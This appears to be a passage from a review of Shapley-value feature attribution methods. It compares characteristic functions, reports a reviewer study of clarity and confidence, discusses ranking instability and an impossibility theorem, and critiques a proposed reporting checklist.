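No function did best on every measure. The filtered function had the best insertion result and the most concentrated scores, but its scores were also the most sensitive to small changes. The zero baseline had the best deletion result, and the uniform function's scores were the least sensitive. Many of the differences between functions are small compared with the variation between datasets and models. For example, the zero baseline's deletion result of 0.11 has a standard deviation of 0.08.

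Deletion and insertion tests also have a circularity problem, because they too require replacement values for the absent features. Sarpong and Commey warn that the results depend heavily on this choice. For instance, a test that replaced deleted features with zeros would tend to favour the zero baseline. The altered inputs may also be off-manifold. One remedy is to retrain the model without the top-ranked features and measure the loss of accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and no longer tests the original model.

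The researchers also compared the eight functions' feature rankings. The two marginal functions produced largely similar rankings, while the zero baseline's rankings agreed poorly with those from the functions that draw on real data.

### What the reviewers did with the explanations

Each reviewer saw the case's data, the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short sentences generated from those values. The reviewer judged the case as "risk" or "no risk", reported weak, moderate or strong confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The program varied the characteristic function at random, did not show reviewers which one was in use, and omitted the explanation in some reviews.

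The researchers report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 60% means odds of 1.5. An odds ratio is the number by which a condition multiplies those odds, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. For accuracy and confidence, the comparison is with reviews that had no explanation. For clarity, it is with the average explanation:

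| Characteristic function | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal, drawn together | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal, drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

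If reviewers found 60% of average explanations clear, an odds ratio of 0.57 would lower that to 46%, and a ratio of 1.52 would raise it to 70%. So the choice of characteristic function can greatly affect whether people feel they understand an explanation.

No function reliably improved accuracy. The paper also reports no meaningful effect on review time, but that claim is less accurate, since the typical review took about 16% longer with the zero baseline than with no explanation, and about 11% longer with the uniform function. Reviewers also found the explanations from these two functions confusing.

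Conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline explanations raised confidence the most. If people are strongly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises that share to 61%. This could cause harm where an organisation uses confidence to decide which cases get a second review. Out of 1,000 cases, about 110 more would skip it. If 80% of the initial decisions are right, and the rate is no higher among those 110, about 22 more errors would go without a second review.

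The paper describes this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The warning is reasonable, but the results do not establish the bias. A direct test would check whether people follow the model's wrong scores more often when they see an explanation. Overall accuracy can hide this effect, because an explanation might make people follow both good and bad advice more often.

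### Limits of the analyst study

The finding about accuracy is also less certain than the finding about confidence. For conditional explanations, the standard error implies a 95% range for the accuracy ratio of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. If accuracy without an explanation is 80%, the study is compatible with anything from 73% to 85% with a conditional explanation. That rules out a very large benefit, but a smaller, useful one is still possible. Each of the nine conditions had only about 415 reviews, if the program divided them evenly.

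Estimation error is a bigger problem for the comparison between functions. The network identified the correct top feature in only 63% of cases for the conditional function and 53% for the counterfactual one. The screen showed four features, so reviewers would often have seen the wrong one in first place. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences in their results to the functions rather than to approximation. This is plausible for the six functions with recovery rates of 80% or more, but the other two had the largest effects on confidence. Reviewers became more confident with these explanations, but accurate conditional or counterfactual scores might have affected them differently. Poor estimates cannot fully explain the increase, though, because the mean baseline raised confidence almost as much and had a recovery rate of 83%.

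Drawing the missing features separately gave the clearest explanations, and the paper suggests that people may find the logic of this method easier to follow. But the other marginal function produced similar rankings, and the difference between 1.52 and 1.18 could easily be due to chance. The paper recommends marginal and conditional functions in general for clarity, although only separate drawing was reliably clearer than average.

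Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew a lot about machine learning, so they may read a bar chart of Shapley values differently from a loan officer or a nurse.

Perhaps the most useful result is that none of the automatic measures predicted higher human ratings of clarity or confidence, even after the researchers adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience. Reviewers were less confident when scores were more concentrated, contrary to the common assumption that people prefer short explanations. They rated the zero baseline and the filtered function least clear, although these two functions scored best on deletion and insertion.

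### How far rankings move

Other recent studies measure how much explanations change, but not whether people notice. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, ranks features by the average change in the output when one feature's value is replaced and the others are held fixed. This score is not a Shapley value, because it includes only the marginal contribution a feature makes when it joins last. Oh draws the replacement values either from all training rows or only from rows similar to the case being explained.

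Switching between the two changed the rankings considerably. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, lay between 0.47 and 0.82, meaning that between 9% and 27% of feature pairs changed order. The top three features overlapped by 50% to 93%. Because only one feature is missing at a time, the model receives relatively few unrealistic values. The choice could matter more for full Shapley values, which also use coalitions with many missing features.

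*φ-Table* (2025) compares six Shapley-based rankings of a neural network's features across a whole dataset and finds that the top five features differ noticeably. The six include marginal, conditional and baseline versions, but others divide the model's accuracy or the variance of its output among the features. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different quantities rather than from how missing features are treated.

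The amount of disagreement also depends on the metric. Hwang and colleagues repeatedly redrew the background rows for a fixed model and compared the differences between runs with those between randomly generated explanations. Almost no pair of runs differed more than the random reference when they measured the distance between the two lists of scores. When they compared the top three features instead, between 24% and 49% of pairs differed more than the reference for one type of neural network, depending on the dataset. A tiny change in scores can reorder features that have similar scores.

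Explanations of confident predictions were also unstable, so a user cannot take high confidence as a sign that the explanation is stable. A better way of choosing background rows helped only a little. On the credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers, it reduced the share of comparisons in which the top feature differed from 42.9% to 32%.

Shapley values are especially prone to such reversals when related features share a fixed total. Suppose two features have scores of 5.1 and 4.9. If the first loses 0.2, the second must gain 0.2, and the order reverses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) calculates the effect for a group of m features whose scores vary equally. The variance of the gap between two scores is m/(m − 1) times as large as it would be if the scores varied independently. That doubles the variance for two features and raises it by a quarter for five. (For groups of four or more, this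 is an average over pairs, unless all pairs are equally correlated.)

Disagreement between attribution methods is even more common. Krishna and co-workers compared six methods and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey, who cite this comparison, argue that such disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods use the same characteristic function, baseline and other settings. Before calling two methods inconsistent, researchers should check that both explain the same output with the same features, compare their characteristic functions, and measure each method's estimation error.

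This is good advice for testing methods, but it is too strict for bias audits, where a gap between the marginal and conditional scores can be informative.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and co-authors, proves a limit on how reliably attribution scores can show what a model does. The theorem covers every attribution method that is linear and complete (another term for efficient), so switching between the baseline, marginal and conditional functions does not avoid the limit. It also applies to Integrated Gradients.

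A feature can have the same score in two models that respond to it in opposite directions. If a model has only one feature and the characteristic function is marginal or conditional, the feature's score must equal the prediction minus the average prediction, by completeness. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the case to explain has x = 5. The models f = x and f = 10 − x both predict 5 and average 5, so x scores 0 in both. But raising x increases the first model's output and reduces the second's. Adding the same smooth bump, centred on 5, to both models would give x the same positive score in each, but the models would still respond in opposite directions. Similar pairs exist for a fixed baseline.

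The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near a case, such as whether raising the applicant's income slightly would raise the score. The user has a rule for answering it from the attributions. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of correctly answering "yes", and specificity its chance of correctly answering "no", each for the model on which it does worst. If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, then

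sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule based on the scores can do better than guessing in this worst-case sense.

The theorem describes what flexible models can do and does not establish how often the models people use behave this way. If the user knows that the model is linear, for example, a marginal score reveals the direction of the effect whenever the feature's value differs from its average. The theorem's main result concerns how little the scores of even one method may reveal, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that attribution methods must disagree.

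Bilodeau and co-authors recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can raise the income in the input and run the model again. This requires no feature attribution, but the developer still has to decide whether to change savings too. Developers can also use this approach to test whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

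### What a study should report

Since a Shapley value has no definite meaning without its characteristic function, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They published it in July 2026 as a proposal and not an agreed standard. It has ten items, which they illustrate with a credit-risk model:

| What to state | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | boosted decision trees, probability of default |
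| Features and how the scores are displayed | 14 columns of the dataset |
| Baseline or reference data | 1,000 rows sampled from the training data |
| Characteristic function | marginal |
| How the method handles coalitions | exact TreeSHAP calculation |
| Axioms that hold | efficiency, symmetry, dummy and others |
| Approximation error and randomness | none |
| Whether the scores change when the model is randomised | yes |
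| A test of faithfulness and one of stability | infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known problems | income and debt ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when the input is perturbed. It tests faithfulness, so the example lacks the stability test that the checklist requires.

TreeSHAP is exact only for the 1,000 chosen rows, and another sample would give slightly different scores, so the claim of no sampling error is also too strong. The effect is probably smaller than Hwang and colleagues found with 100 rows, but it is still worth measuring.

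Readers can't identify the characteristic function from the software's name alone. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal function by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), but readers who know only that a study used TreeSHAP can't be sure which function it used.

Uncertainty is harder to report for global importance, which developers often calculate by averaging absolute Shapley values across all cases. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the obvious estimate of this average can be biased when the aim is to explain the real outcome, because errors in the fitted model carry over into the scores. They provide a correction and confidence intervals for marginal importance. For conditional importance, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two leading packages, shapr and xplainfi, lack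 confidence intervals with proven accuracy.

The checklist has no item for the decision an explanation should support, or for tests with the people who will use it. Sarpong and Commey say elsewhere in their survey that such tests are rare and often the most relevant to decisions. Both items are worth adding, because researchers could otherwise complete all ten existing items for the filtered function, report its excellent insertion result, and never learn that reviewers found its explanations confusing.
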